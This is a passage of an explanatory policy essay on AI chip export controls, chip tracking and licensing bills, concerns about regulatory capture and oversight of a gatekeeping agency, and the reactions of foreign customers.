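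For chips, a better-funded BIS working inside a supplier club meets more of the requirements than either alone. The club supplies the cooperation BIS lacks, and its other members would make it more awkward for a president to trade a control away. A US-China arrangement does worst against the requirements, but it is the only design that could limit what Chinese labs do with chips they already have. The registry and location checks would also be useful for such an arrangement later, so building them now would not commit anyone to either policy.

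### Would AI companies control their own regulator?

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that large labs can afford lawyers and evaluators that a startup can't, and that a regulator with too few experts will hire from the labs and adopt their view of what is safe. The same can happen with chips, as when Nvidia consulted Chinese buyers on the conditions for H200 sales.

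A high threshold would protect startups, since few could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned rule on model weights. The proposed wait would apply first to whichever lab is ahead, so it would be odd for a leading lab to ask for it only to hold back competitors. However, making every lab wait could also preserve the current ranking. A high threshold also would not reduce large labs' influence on the tests. Publishing the test criteria and banning evaluators from taking jobs with companies they have just tested would help.

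### Who would check the gatekeeper?

An agency that decides who may use the most powerful chips and models could reward friends and punish critics. This concern is plausible because the order against Anthropic came while the government was in litigation with the company over a separate matter. The Chip Security text would keep the 2018 act's exemption from ordinary court review. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced chip and a check of that license before the chip could connect. Whoever ran that system could shut down a data center by refusing to renew its license.

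Supporters of gatekeeping reply that power over AI is already concentrated. Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos Preview in April 2026, and a customer it turned down had no right to an explanation. A public agency can at least be required to give reasons and a hearing, but this reply is good only if the law actually requires them. Without an outside appeal, a rejected customer would face two decisions it can't challenge, one from the company and one from the government. Foster's operating licenses would need much stronger protections than a location check does, because a mistaken refusal can stop a hospital's computers, rather than just start an inquiry as a mistaken location alarm does.

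### Would foreign customers buy from someone else?

A bank in Brazil may not want a chip that reports to a foreign government. CSIS warns that badly designed requirements could erode the trust that American leadership in chips depends on. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that tracking risks doing more harm than good.

For now, these customers have few alternatives, since Huawei can't meet demand at home. Tracking could also open markets. The Chip Security text directs Commerce to consider looser export rules for countries whose chips have security mechanisms. A Malaysian data center that can prove where its chips are and who rents them should have a shorter wait.

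Foreign competition will probably grow toward the end of the decade, and the June text makes some allowance for this. Commerce would assess foreign chips every year. It could waive the tracking requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were contrary to national security interests, and if its other powers had failed to deal with a large supply of untracked foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days beforehand. This is the closest the three bills come to a stated test for ending a control, but it applies only to tracking, and the officials who run the program would decide whether to grant the waiver.
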